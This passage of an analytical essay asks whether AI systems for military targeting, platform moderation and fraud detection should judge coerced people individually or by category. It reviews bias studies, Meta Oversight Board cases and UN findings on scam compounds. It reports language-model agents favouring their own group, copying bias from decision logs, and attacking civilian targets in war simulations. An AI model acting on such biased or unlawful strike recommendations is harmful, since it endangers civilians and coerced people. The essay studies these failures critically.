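A better experiment would describe a soldier in a trench and independently vary his penalty for refusing the call-up (nothing, prison or a firing squad), how dangerous he is (two levels), and which of two sides he is on, in case the model favours one. For each of the twelve versions, a model would rate how much he is to blame and, in a separate conversation, choose whether to strike, keep watching or offer him a chance to surrender. Soldiers, military lawyers and members of the public would answer the same questions. The researchers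 could then add irrelevant details, and repeat everything with the clerk and the scam worker, using penalties that suit their cases.

They should also include a man who is no more dangerous than the others but enjoys the war. If a model blames the threatened man less but recommends the same action for everyone, the gap that Hosseini and colleagues found extends to adversaries. If it offers the threatened man a chance to surrender and treats the enthusiast like any other volunteer, it follows the harm-reducing rule. But if it is quicker to recommend killing the enthusiast, it uses blame to choose targets, and an army should not give it any evidence about character.

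## Whether judging individuals lowers or raises bias

Evidence about a person can do harm if a system interprets it differently depending on the person's group. Intergroup bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to favour one's own group over another, even when the boundary between them is arbitrary. An army's operators will have some of this bias, and the software that advises them may too.

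There are two plausible views about how judging individuals affects this bias. On the first, which I'll call the correction hypothesis, category rules bring in stereotypes, which facts about the person correct. An operator who knows only that a man is an enemy soldier will imagine a typical one, who may be much nastier than the actual conscript. Hearing the conscript tell his mother that he deliberately shoots over people's heads gives the operator better evidence about him than the stereotype did.

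The discretion hypothesis is that considering personal facts creates more opportunities for bias. Someone has to decide whether the conscript is telling his mother the truth, and may be slower to believe him if he comes from a hated nation. A rule that ignores excuses avoids this bias because it gives no weight to any group's excuses.

### What a label suggests

In *The Perception of Variability Within In-Groups and Out-Groups* (1980), Quattrone and Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a young man making a simple choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. Some students thought he attended their own university, and others thought he attended the other one. They then estimated how many students at his university would make the same choice. They tended to generalise more from his choice when they thought he attended the other university, at least if they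 had no strong expectations about what he would choose. Psychologists call this outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own.

An operator who expects enemy soldiers to be much alike has little reason to look for a reluctant one, which gives some support to the correction hypothesis, that judging individuals lowers bias. But after reading one cruel soldier's messages, the same operator may think worse of the next soldier too, so evidence about individuals can also strengthen the stereotype.

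The word "soldier" affects how people see someone's character. *The principle of discrimination* reports two surveys of American online workers, with 300 and 229 participants. They saw soldiers as more dangerous and more courageous than civilians, and thought killing soldiers was more permissible. Soldiers usually are more dangerous, since armies train and arm them, but the label also makes a frightened conscript seem dangerous and courageous.

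Naming a category can have a similar effect on language models. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether seven models associated words from Straattaal, a Dutch street language, with names typical of people with a migration background. All seven did, and the association was strongest in larger and newer models such as Claude-4.5-sonnet and GPT-5.1. When the prompt explicitly named the language varieties and the ethnic categories, the larger models scored close to the maximum. Telling a model that it belonged to the group weakened the association, and telling it that it was an outsider strengthened it. Associating words with names is very different from recommending a strike, but more capable models may not have fewer stereotypes.

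People can also apply a simple rule unequally. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll and colleagues told players of a video game to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. Under time pressure, the players mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Bias affected their judgment even though the rule only required them to recognise a gun and did not mention race or allow for excuses.

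### Explaining a shove

The social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew proposed in 1979 that people tend to attribute an outgroup's bad acts to character and its good acts to luck, effort or circumstances. He called this the ultimate attribution error. If he was right, people will tend to overlook coercion when a member of an outgroup does something bad, because coercion is an explanation based on circumstances rather than character.

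WordDisk's *Ultimate attribution error* describes an experiment in which white students watched one person give another an ambiguous shove. They generally attributed it to a violent disposition if the person shoving was Black and to outside pressures if that person was white. In the psychologist Birt Duncan's 1976 report of the study, 75 per cent of the students called the shove violent when a Black man shoved a white man, compared with 17 per cent when a white man shoved a Black man.

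Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies in 1990 and found only limited support for Pettigrew's claim, so operators may sometimes accept an enemy's excuse. But the shove experiment does support the discretion hypothesis when the evidence is ambiguous and the observer has to supply the explanation, as is often the case with coercion.

### When personal facts help

Clear evidence about an individual seems to reduce bias much more effectively. In *Sex Stereotypes and Social Judgment* (1980), Locksley and colleagues found that students expected men to be more assertive than women when they knew little else about them. A single example of someone behaving assertively removed the difference. Kunda and Thagard reviewed many such experiments in *Forming Impressions from Social Attributes, Traits, and Behaviors* (1996) and concluded that information about the individual usually affects people's judgments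 far more than stereotypes do.

Darley and Gross obtained a more troubling result in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects* (1983). Princeton students watched a video that presented a girl called Hannah as coming from either a rich or a poor family. Asked about her ability on that basis alone, they gave similar estimates for both. Other students also watched her take a test, on which she got some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong. These students rated the rich Hannah well above the poor one, although her answers were identical. They had apparently been reluctant to judge her by her background until they had some evidence that seemed to justify it. (Researchers who tried to repeat the experiment had mixed results.)

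Together these studies suggest that each hypothesis holds for a different kind of evidence. A recording of the conscript's commander threatening to shoot him would probably make an operator less biased. A file containing a record of two late arrivals, a joke about deserting and a photograph of him smiling with his rifle might make the operator more biased and more confident than having no file would.

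### Judging a soldier by his side

An operator's opinion of the enemy's cause may also affect how he reads the conscript's file. *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (Sagan and Valentino, 2019) tested this with news stories about a war between two imaginary countries, Eastland and Westria. Each of 750 Americans read one of five stories. In one, Eastland invaded without provocation and killed 500 soldiers at a Westrian base. In another, Eastland made the same attack after Westria invaded.

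According to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* (2019), 62.8 per cent of those who read about self-defence thought the attacking soldiers had acted ethically, compared with 22 per cent of those who read about aggression. McMahan could accept this result, because he thinks a soldier's cause affects what the soldier may do. But he could not accept the responses to a scenario in which Eastland's soldiers also massacred unarmed women and children. Sagan and Valentino report in the notes to their article that 43 per cent wanted no punishment if the killers were fighting for a just cause, compared with 18.5 per cent if they were not.

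The third story described Eastland's aggressors as unwilling conscripts who did not believe in the war. Sagan and Valentino had an analyst say that the soldiers would fight hard, whether they were conscripts or volunteers, so that readers would think both equally likely to win. Stanford News reports that 40.6 per cent favoured executing soldiers for taking part in the unjust war, while 21.8 per cent still favoured executing the conscripts. If those figures are comparable, learning about coercion roughly halved support for execution, as the correction hypothesis predicts. But the story changed both how the soldiers had joined and what they believed, so it is unclear which mattered.

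Other scholars have questioned how much the survey proves. *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019) warns against drawing broad conclusions from it, and *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* (2019) points out that the answers cluster at the extremes. But other experiments have produced a similar pattern. *A fundamental asymmetry in judgments of soldiers at war* (Watkins and Goodwin, 2019) examined whether people judge soldiers on the two sides as moral equals. In one scenario, described in Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality*, a soldier shoots an enemy fleeing a firefight. Participants thought this much more defensible if the soldier was on the just side. The same was true of most of the acts tested, including torturing a prisoner.

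The people in Sagan and Valentino's survey had no stake in Eastland or Westria, whereas soldiers on both sides of a real war usually think their own cause is just. If they judge enemies individually, each side is likely to start by assuming that the other side's soldiers are wrongdoers. This supports the discretion hypothesis, although a category rule that lets each army decide who counts as a wrongdoer would have the same problem. Walzer's rule avoids it by treating both armies alike.

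### Judges with and without guidelines

Criminal courts offer a closer comparison between rules and discretion. For almost two decades, US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which set a range of prison terms based mainly on the offence and the defendant's criminal record. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges could give more weight to personal circumstances.

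Crystal Yang's *Free at Last?* (2015) found that after the ruling, Black defendants' sentences rose by almost two months relative to those of comparable white defendants, as the discretion hypothesis predicts. But Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi's *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) found no evidence that the ruling had widened the gap. It traced much of the gap to prosecutors, who more often charged Black defendants with offences that carried a mandatory minimum sentence.

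If Starr and Rehavi are right, a strict rule may only move discretion to whoever decides which cases fall under it. In war, that person is the analyst who decides whether someone belongs to a hostile group. An army could treat all members of the group alike and still be biased if it accepts weaker evidence of membership for men from one province than for men from another.

### Sixty-four agents dividing points

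Researchers have begun to test AI agents for intergroup bias with an old method from psychology. They assign participants to groups with meaningless names and ask them to divide points between two others. Any favouritism must come from the group division itself, because participants have no other information on which to base their choice.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with 64 agents, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two students, and received none itself. Option 7 was roughly neutral, and lower numbers favoured the first student at the second's expense. The agents chose options close to 7 when both students belonged to the same group, but lower ones when the first student belonged to the agent's own group and the second to the other group.

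| What favouring one's own group cost the other group | Average option, other group made up of agents | Average option, other group made up of humans |
|---|---|---|
| About twice what one's own group gained | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| The same as one's own group gained | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half what one's own group gained | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents favoured their own group least when doing so did the most harm to the other group. Even so, one agent gave its classmate 19 points and took 14 from the other student, explaining that it wanted to support its own group.

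The bias disappeared when the agents were told that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues think this is because the model has learned a norm about treating people that applies only when it believes people are involved. They argue that bias can therefore return when an agent is unsure whether the others are human, but they showed only that it returned after they planted false beliefs that the others were not. A safeguard that stopped agents from storing unverified claims about identity brought their choices back to roughly neutral.

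This is encouraging for the conscript, who is clearly human on the drone's video. It may be less encouraging for the clerk and the scam worker, because moderation and fraud systems deal with accounts, many of which are automated. Nobody has shown that an agent treats an account more harshly when it is unsure whether a person is behind it, but that would be easy to test.

The experiment shows that a group label alone can bias an agent, which is the first half of the correction hypothesis. It can't show whether personal facts would have reduced the bias, because the agents knew nothing about the two students except their groups.

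### The label against the record

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents some personal facts. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups played ten rounds of a game in which they divided points. Chen then tested each agent on single decisions, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

The first result casts some doubt on experiments like Wang and colleagues'. The group label alone produced large favouritism in most models when the agent gave up nothing by giving points, but the effect shrank sharply when the agent could keep points for itself. With GPT-4.1-mini, for example, it fell from 6.2 points out of 10 to 1.8. Chen concludes that the effect was large mostly because the agent had nothing to lose. However, an agent that recommends strikes has nothing of its own to lose either, so the version in which the agent couldn't keep points might be the better guide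 to targeting.

Chen also wrote artificial histories for the agents to read. In one, each group had favoured its own members. In another, everyone had shared equally. In a third, the groups had favoured their own members, but one member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it, while one outsider had been generous to it. The agent then divided points between those two, with their group labels hidden. The table gives the points for the member of the agent's own group minus the points for the outsider.

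| Model | Groups favoured their own | Everyone shared equally | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −4.0 |

The last column is the best evidence so far for the correction hypothesis in machines. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models rewarded the generous outsider, while the four smallest, including the one Wang and colleagues used, still favoured the stingy insider. In a capable model, a person's record can outweigh his group, at least when the record is short, numerical and beyond dispute, unlike a conscript's claim that he fires high.

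Group labels still had some effect. When Chen displayed them, GPT-4o went from favouring the generous outsider by 1.3 points to favouring the stingy insider by 1.4. An army or a platform could therefore remove the labels before a model assesses somebody's excuse, but this would only partly help, because names, places and dialect also reveal a person's group, as the Straattaal study illustrates.

Individual judgments of wrongdoing also showed bias. When they learned that someone had cheated, most models gave the cheater nothing. But o3 and several of the older and smaller models were 1 to 4.3 points more lenient toward a cheater from their own group than toward an outsider who had done the same. The discretion hypothesis predicts this kind of bias, though the effect here was small.

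The first column may hold the most important result for an army. GPT-6-astra looked unbiased when the agents played the game themselves, splitting its points equally in 590 of 592 replies. After it read a history in which each group favoured its own, it favoured its own group too. An AI agent could pick up bias in the same way from a log of past decisions, for example if operators had given conscripts from one ethnic group a chance to surrender and shelled those from another. Testing a copy of the model that hadn't read the log would not detect the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 barely copied the favouritism, so the problem isn't inevitable.

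### Whose fear sounds real

To assess duress, a system may have to judge how frightened somebody was. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) tested four open models on a related task in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*. They told a model to adopt an identity, such as a white person or a person from Ukraine, then asked it to rate how strongly the person in one of 6,050 short accounts felt an emotion. They varied that person's race, nationality or religion while keeping the account the same.

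The models mostly gave higher ratings when the person judging and the person being judged had the same identity. The gap was largest in Llama-3.1-8B. With the standard prompt, it rated emotions about 29 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the two people came from different countries. Of all the nationality pairs, its average rating was lowest when a Palestinian judged an Israeli's emotions, and it also gave low ratings when a Ukrainian judged a Russian's. The gap was small in the larger Llama-3.1-70B and sometimes reversed.

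Hou and colleagues' results support the discretion hypothesis, because the models interpreted identical personal facts differently. But the models were playing a role, so one that rated a Russian's fear low when told to be Ukrainian may have been predicting how a Ukrainian would react rather than giving its own judgment. Even so, a developer who begins a targeting system's instructions by telling it that it is a loyal officer of one side may be adding a bias that the model would not otherwise have. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts that emphasized the assigned identity more strongly increased the gap.

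### Where the war is

Two studies have tested language models on military decisions. Neither gave the models facts about why individual soldiers were fighting, so they are mainly evidence about whether models apply a category rule evenly.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 136 real conflicts since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and asked nine models what to do. Three of the nine also judged, by majority vote, whether each recommendation complied with the laws of war, using checklists written by military law experts. Using models as judges of a test they are also taking is a weakness. Compliance ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Compressing that model to make it faster reduced its compliance to 7.5 per cent. Most violations seemed to occur because a model did not notice that a legal rule applied.

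The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union. Li and colleagues describe the violence and humanitarian dilemmas in the two regions as comparable. Any protection a refusal offers would therefore reach people in only one of them. A refusal may not protect anyone if the operator then switches to a model that doesn't refuse.

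Refusals can also hide bias. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B often declined to divide points between groups, and its refusal rate varied greatly by condition. A researcher who compared only the answers it gave would be comparing different selections of cases.

The earlier study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), used GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, which newer models have since replaced. In each of 90 simulations, six agents ran imaginary countries through a 14-turn crisis. The versions of the scenario differed only in location: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The law clearly prohibited attacks on civilian targets such as hospitals. Attacks on dual-use targets such as power stations and ports, which serve both civilians and the military, required judging whether the military gain was worth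 the harm.

Location made no significant difference to how often the models attacked civilian targets. The choice of model mattered much more. LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, and Gemini-2.5 did so in about one-sixth. Location did sometimes affect how often the models attacked dual-use targets. Gemini-2.5 attacked them 82 per cent more often in the Middle East and 56 per cent more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. LLaMA-3.1 attacked them 48 per cent more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

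This looks like weak evidence for the discretion hypothesis. Regional differences appeared where the models had to use judgment and not where the rule was clear. But Drinkall ran each model only ten times per region, and strikes on civilian targets were much rarer than strikes on dual-use ones, so a real regional difference for civilian targets would have been harder to detect.

### Testing both rules on the same people

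Hardly any of these studies compare a category rule with individual judgment on the same cases. The sentencing research comes closest, but it concerns human judges and convicted defendants. A direct test for AI systems would need files on people whose circumstances the researchers already know, so in practice the people would be invented. Each file would have two versions that differ only in the details that reveal the person's group. The same model would assess every file three times: once under a category rule, once with freedom to weigh personal facts, and once under the harm-reducing rule, which lets those facts only soften its recommendation.

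The results would have to include each kind of error for each group. Suppose groups A and B each have 9,000 civilians and 1,000 fighters, 300 of them coerced. The system mistakes 1 per cent of A's civilians and 2 per cent of B's for fighters. When allowed to consider personal facts, it clears half of those misidentified civilians. It also recognises 80 per cent of A's coerced fighters and 50 per cent of B's, but wrongly accepts excuses from 10 per cent of A's willing fighters and 5 per cent of B's.

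| Rule and group | Civilians treated as fighters | Coerced fighters treated as willing | Willing fighters treated as coerced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule, A | 90 | 300 | 0 |
| Category rule, B | 180 | 300 | 0 |
| Individual judgment, A | 45 | 60 | 70 |
| Individual judgment, B | 90 | 150 | 35 |

Adding the first two columns shows that the category rule treats 390 people in A and 480 in B too harshly, while individual judgment does so to 105 in A and 240 in B. Individual judgment halves the number in B, but B's members are now more than twice as likely as A's to be treated too harshly, up from about a quarter more likely. Whether individual judgment has lowered or raised bias depends on whether one cares about the harm to B or the gap between B and A.

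A company could truthfully advertise either result, so a buyer should ask for the whole table. Someone who defends judging by category would reject the middle column because, in their view, attacking a coerced fighter is not an error. The first column would still matter to them, because it shows that even the category rule treats the two groups differently.

Researchers would need many files to detect smaller gaps. If the system recognised 80 per cent of coerced fighters in one group and 75 per cent in the other, they would need files on roughly 1,100 coerced fighters from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if they compared matched versions of the same file. Testing that many files is cheap with a language model and expensive with human reviewers, but the researchers should still test human reviewers on at least some of them. They should also count refusals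 separately, and repeat the test after the model has read a log of biased past decisions.

Tests of AI systems should also vary how clear the evidence of coercion is. The experiments on people suggest that clear evidence, such as a recorded threat, will narrow the gap in how groups are judged, while a few ambiguous details will widen it. If the same is true of AI systems, an army could limit its system to clear evidence, but the system would then miss many people whose captors left no evidence.

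## Moderating members of banned organisations online

A platform can often remove a post without judging the person who wrote it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does this for some violations but decides others by whether the person belongs to a banned organisation.

### How Meta's ban works

Meta keeps an unpublished list of organisations and people it considers dangerous. The public version of its policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, divides the list into two tiers. The first contains terrorist, hate and criminal organisations, including those on several US government lists. The second includes armed groups that fight armies without deliberately attacking civilians.

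Meta removes "representation" of first-tier groups, which means saying that one is a member or running a page on a group's behalf. It also removes support for these groups, from sending money to passing on their official communications, and glorification of their violence. Passing on a second-tier group's official communications doesn't by itself break the rules.

The rule on representation applies to members of banned organisations, but mostly to those who display their membership. Leaders and prominent members are not allowed accounts, while an ordinary fighter who never mentions the group can probably keep his. The rules on glorification and support apply to anyone's posts.

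Meta lets users report news about banned organisations, discuss them neutrally or condemn them. But users must make their purpose clear, and Meta removes the post if it can't tell what the purpose is.

Violations also bring strikes against an account. Strikes under this policy are usually severe strikes, which can stop someone from broadcasting live or buying advertisements. Enough of them can lead Meta to disable the account. Users can appeal against a removal, and if they win, Meta cancels the strike.

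### A report about girls' schools

In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in India posted on Facebook that the Taliban's spokesman had promised to reopen girls' schools in March. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes what happened next. (The Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company.)

Another user began to report the post but did not finish. The incomplete report still triggered a classifier, software that looks for probable violations, which sent the post to an Urdu-speaking reviewer. The reviewer removed it as praise of a terrorist organisation. The page's administrator got two strikes and could not create public posts for three days. On appeal, a second reviewer upheld the removal. The post then went into a queue meant to catch mistakes, but fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers worked on that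 queue and none reached it. Meta restored the post only after the Board took up the case.

The policy already allowed news reports, so both reviewers had applied it wrongly. The Board put much of the blame on the reviewers' instructions, which were to remove anything that "makes people think more positively about" a listed group. Meta has since replaced its ban on praise with the narrower ban on glorification.

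Meta told the Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer what a user intended, because this reduces bias and lets the company apply its policy at scale. This is the discretion hypothesis again, and the worry is reasonable. But Meta's rule still depends on intention and makes users responsible for stating it, which favours people who know the rules and can speak freely. The clerk can hardly condemn the communiqué he posts each Friday, and even labelling it "for information only" might annoy his employers.

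### The rebels who became the government

The Oversight Board considered this problem in *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025). In late 2024 two Syrians posted speeches by leaders of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the armed group that was about to overthrow President Bashar al-Assad. One speech told Assad's soldiers that they could flee, defect or be killed, which a reluctant conscript might have wanted to hear. One post had no caption, and the other's caption only named the speaker and the offensive. Meta removed both posts within minutes and gave each user a severe strike.

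A majority of the Board agreed that the posts broke Meta's rules but wanted them restored. They thought people living under a repressive government may have good reason to keep their comments short, and that Syrians needed news of the offensive to stay safe. A minority disagreed, because the posts relayed orders to kill and contained little that would help civilians protect themselves.

The HTS leader Ahmed al-Sharaa then became Syria's interim president, with many former members of the group in senior posts. In February 2025 Meta secretly told its moderators to allow his official statements, but not those of other members of his government. The United States took HTS off its list of foreign terrorist organisations in July, and the United Nations later removed the group from its sanctions list. SNHR's *Delisting Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and al-Nusra from UN Sanctions* (2026) reports that the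 American decision relied on the group's announced dissolution and the new government's commitment to fight terrorism.

The group's conduct had changed, so there was a case for changing its category. But a clerk who had registered births for HTS throughout would have been doing the same job before and after the date. His right to run a page would have depended on decisions in Washington and at Meta, and he might never have heard about Meta's decision.

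### The clerk's page

Suppose that Meta lists the clerk's armed group in its first tier. The table compares three ways of treating him.

| | Rule on membership | Rule on content | Content rule, with a model that reads context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and burial notices | Disappear with the page | Stay, unless they count as official communications | Stay, as local services |
| Friday communiqué | Disappears with the page | Comes down | Comes down, unless it contains something like an evacuation warning |
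| The clerk's own account | Gets a severe strike | Gets a severe strike for each communiqué | Could get a lighter penalty |

Meta's policy would probably lead to the outcome in the first column, because the clerk runs the page on the group's behalf. But Meta has sometimes made exceptions. Journalists obtained internal documents showing that in September 2021 it allowed posts by the Taliban's interior ministry on matters such as traffic rules, and two health ministry posts about COVID-19. The Syrian case also revealed that moderators use a longer list of permitted topics than the one users can see, which includes "local community services" and disaster relief. The clerk's notices might therefore qualify for an exception, but he has no way of knowing to ask for one.

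A language model could read the whole page and identify it as a registry's. It might also detect that forty other town offices publish the same communiqué within the same hour, which suggests that somebody has ordered them to. It still couldn't determine what would happen to a clerk who refused, and a clerk who admired the group would post the same text.

The clerk's reasons hardly affect whether the platform should remove the communiqué, because readers see the same propaganda whatever they are. His reasons do matter for the penalty, but the platform may not need to discover them. It could decide that anyone who posts a group's text on an office page without adding their own praise loses the post but gets no severe strike. This would spare the coerced clerk, though it would also spare a few enthusiasts.

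Armed groups would soon learn that they could easily publish propaganda through town offices. After a few violations, the platform could have moderators check the page's posts before they appear. That would delay the burial notices and take up moderators' time, but it would stop the communiqués without taking away the clerk's account.

### One word

Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed" tested whether a platform can replace a crude rule with a better one at scale. The word, often translated as "martyr", is also used for victims of accidents and disasters, and is a given name in some communities. Meta removed every post that applied it to someone on its list of banned people and organisations, even in news reports, and thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase.

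In March 2024 the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* called this disproportionate. It advised Meta to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had listed. News reports would be exempt even if they contained these signals. Moderators can check for the signals without guessing what the writer felt about the dead man, so the new rule distinguishes better between posts but is still fairly simple.

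Meta first tested the rule on a sample of real posts. In *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), Meta reported that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech, and it agreed to adopt them. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that the Board measured the effect among posts with more than 50,000 views and found that the daily number containing “shaheed” rose by 19.5 per cent.

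That figure shows that the change let people say more, but it doesn't measure any harm from the extra posts. CyberWell's *Shaheed* argues that the looser rule lets prohibited content stay online. SMEX, a civil society organisation based in the region, welcomed the Board's advice but complained that Meta's response was vague and that the company still hides its lists of banned groups and phrases.

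### Arabic and Hebrew

The most detailed outside review of Meta's moderation errors covers the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta commissioned it from the consultancy BSR, which published its findings in September 2022. BSR found that Meta had removed too much content in both Arabic and Hebrew, and had also left up content in both languages that it should have removed. Relative to the number of users, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content, while more Hebrew content that broke the rules seemed to stay up.

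Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because it was trained on the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood the dialect. Meta also hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results after a contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. Many people were using the hashtag to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

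BSR found no intentional bias. Better classifiers would have removed only part of the disparity, because the rest came from Meta's rule against praising any listed group. The rule had no exception for praising a group as a government, and Hamas governed Gaza. Palestinians therefore couldn't share some kinds of political content that Israelis could, and would have faced more penalties even if Meta had enforced its policy perfectly.

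The review contains no error rates because nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules. Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024, after the review, it began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. It expects this to reduce errors but gives no figures, and it has said it does not intend to publish how well its classifiers perform in each language.

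Platforms also moderate both too much and too little outside the Middle East. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites documented cases elsewhere in the Global South in which platforms neglected some harmful content while censoring other posts because of keywords taken out of context.

### Language models as moderators

Academic tests do provide error rates by dialect, though for other kinds of harmful speech. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga then tested how well several models matched the majority judgment. The table gives each model's macro-F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases and averages the result over sexist and non-sexist comments. A perfect score is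 1.

| Model | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, a general language model | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| AraBERT, a smaller model trained on these comments | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Fanar, an Arabic-centred language model | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT got similar scores but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 93 per cent of the comments that all three people considered sexist, but also 18 to 23 per cent of those that all three considered harmless. It tended to flag religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about the roles of men and women. AraBERT more often missed sexism that was only implied. If GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged harmless text because it discussed terrorism, it might well remove the newspaper's report about girls' schools.

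None of the models could reliably predict which comments people would disagree about. On most of the tests, GPT-5.6 Terra did no better than a program that only looked at which words occurred. This weakens the case for an obvious safeguard, having the model decide the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. It also supports Sparrow's argument that a machine that can't resolve hard cases can't be trusted to spot them.

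*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on 24,051 requests in standard Arabic and five dialects, which annotators wrote and labelled as safe or unsafe. Four small language models scored between 0.70 and 0.74 and a model trained for the task scored 0.95, but a simple program that counted words and letter sequences scored 0.93. Some subjects, including fraud and hate speech, had only unsafe examples, so a program could often label a request correctly by recognising its subject. That wouldn't work for posts about a banned group, because a journalist and a recruiter may use the same words.

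The trained model's score fell to 0.85 on Moroccan Arabic, the dialect on which GPT-5.6 Terra did best in the other study. A dialect that is easy for one model may be hard for another, so a platform has to test each model it uses on each dialect. Neither study included anyone posting under threat.

### What an appeal can safely add

Platforms can tolerate more mistakes than armies can because they can restore posts, but restoring a post doesn't always undo the harm. A burial notice that reappears a week later is no use to the mourners, and the newspaper could not get back the three days it lost. BSR also found that wrongful strikes stayed on the accounts of people who had not appealed.

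Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and three-quarters of appeals succeed. If users appeal 40 per cent of the removals in the first language and 10 per cent in the second, the platform restores 300 posts in the first and 75 in the second. The appeals system therefore leaves speakers of the second language worse off. People in the clerk's town may be especially unlikely to appeal if they fear drawing attention to themselves.

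In theory, a user who appeals can supply facts that the first reviewer lacked, much as a defendant can in court. This works only if the user knows which facts matter and the reviewer is allowed to consider them. BSR advised Meta to tell users exactly how a post had broken the rules. In December 2025, Meta replied that it already did so in the vast majority of cases and would not prioritise further work on it.

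It is dangerous for the clerk to mention coercion in an appeal, because the armed group may have the page's password or make him unlock his phone. It would be safer for the platform to ask him about the post, for example with a box marked "public service notice" that he could tick even with his supervisor standing behind him. Information about coercion could come from others, such as the civil society groups that Meta calls Trusted Partners, which can report problems to the company directly. A partner might explain, without naming any clerk, that the armed group makes every office in the area publish its communiqués. This would be evidence about the offices as a group, but the platform would use it only to reduce penalties.

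### How much the law decides

Meta may have less freedom than this suggests. US law forbids companies to give "material support" to groups the government lists as foreign terrorist organisations, and Meta won't consider taking a group off its own list while the group is on the relevant US lists. If the law requires Meta to deny a group its services, the clerk's reasons for running the group's page may not matter.

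But Meta evidently thinks it has some discretion. It began allowing al-Sharaa's official statements more than four months before the United States took HTS off its list of foreign terrorist organisations. In the Taliban case, some members of the public told the Board that Meta was using American law as an excuse to restrict more speech than the law required.

Outsiders can't easily tell which restrictions the law requires. Lawfare reported that BSR proposed that Meta fund public research into the question, but Meta declined and said it would rely on its own lawyers. BSR also advised Meta to vary its strikes by organisation and type of violation, which would make little sense if the law fixed the penalties. So even if a platform has to close the registry's page, it can probably let the clerk keep his own account and post the burial notices there.

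## Coerced people in fraud, hacking and gangs

The scam worker in the earlier examples is invented, but United Nations agencies have collected many similar accounts. These suggest that a bank's software, or an AI agent chatting with such a worker, would have trouble telling a captive from a willing fraudster.

### Inside the compounds

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a study by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in the scam centres. About three-quarters of the compounds are in the Mekong region of Southeast Asia. Some cover more than 500 acres and have their own supermarkets and casinos behind high walls topped with barbed wire.

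Recruiters advertise ordinary jobs in sales, restaurants or translation, and may put applicants through typing tests and video interviews. Nearly three-quarters of the 19 survivors OHCHR surveyed had learned of the job from someone they trusted. A few recruits know the work is fraud, but most of them don't expect to be locked in and tortured. One man from Myanmar, in hiding for political reasons, accepted a job he knew involved scamming because he saw no other option.

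Managers typically confiscate workers' passports and make them work 16 hours a day or more. One Thai worker had to bring in $9,500 a day. Managers fine or beat people who miss their targets, keep them in tanks of water for hours, or sell them to other compounds. They ordered one Bangladeshi man to beat fellow workers, and told another worker he could leave if he recruited two people to replace him. A captive may therefore have harmed people inside the compound as well as the strangers he defrauded.

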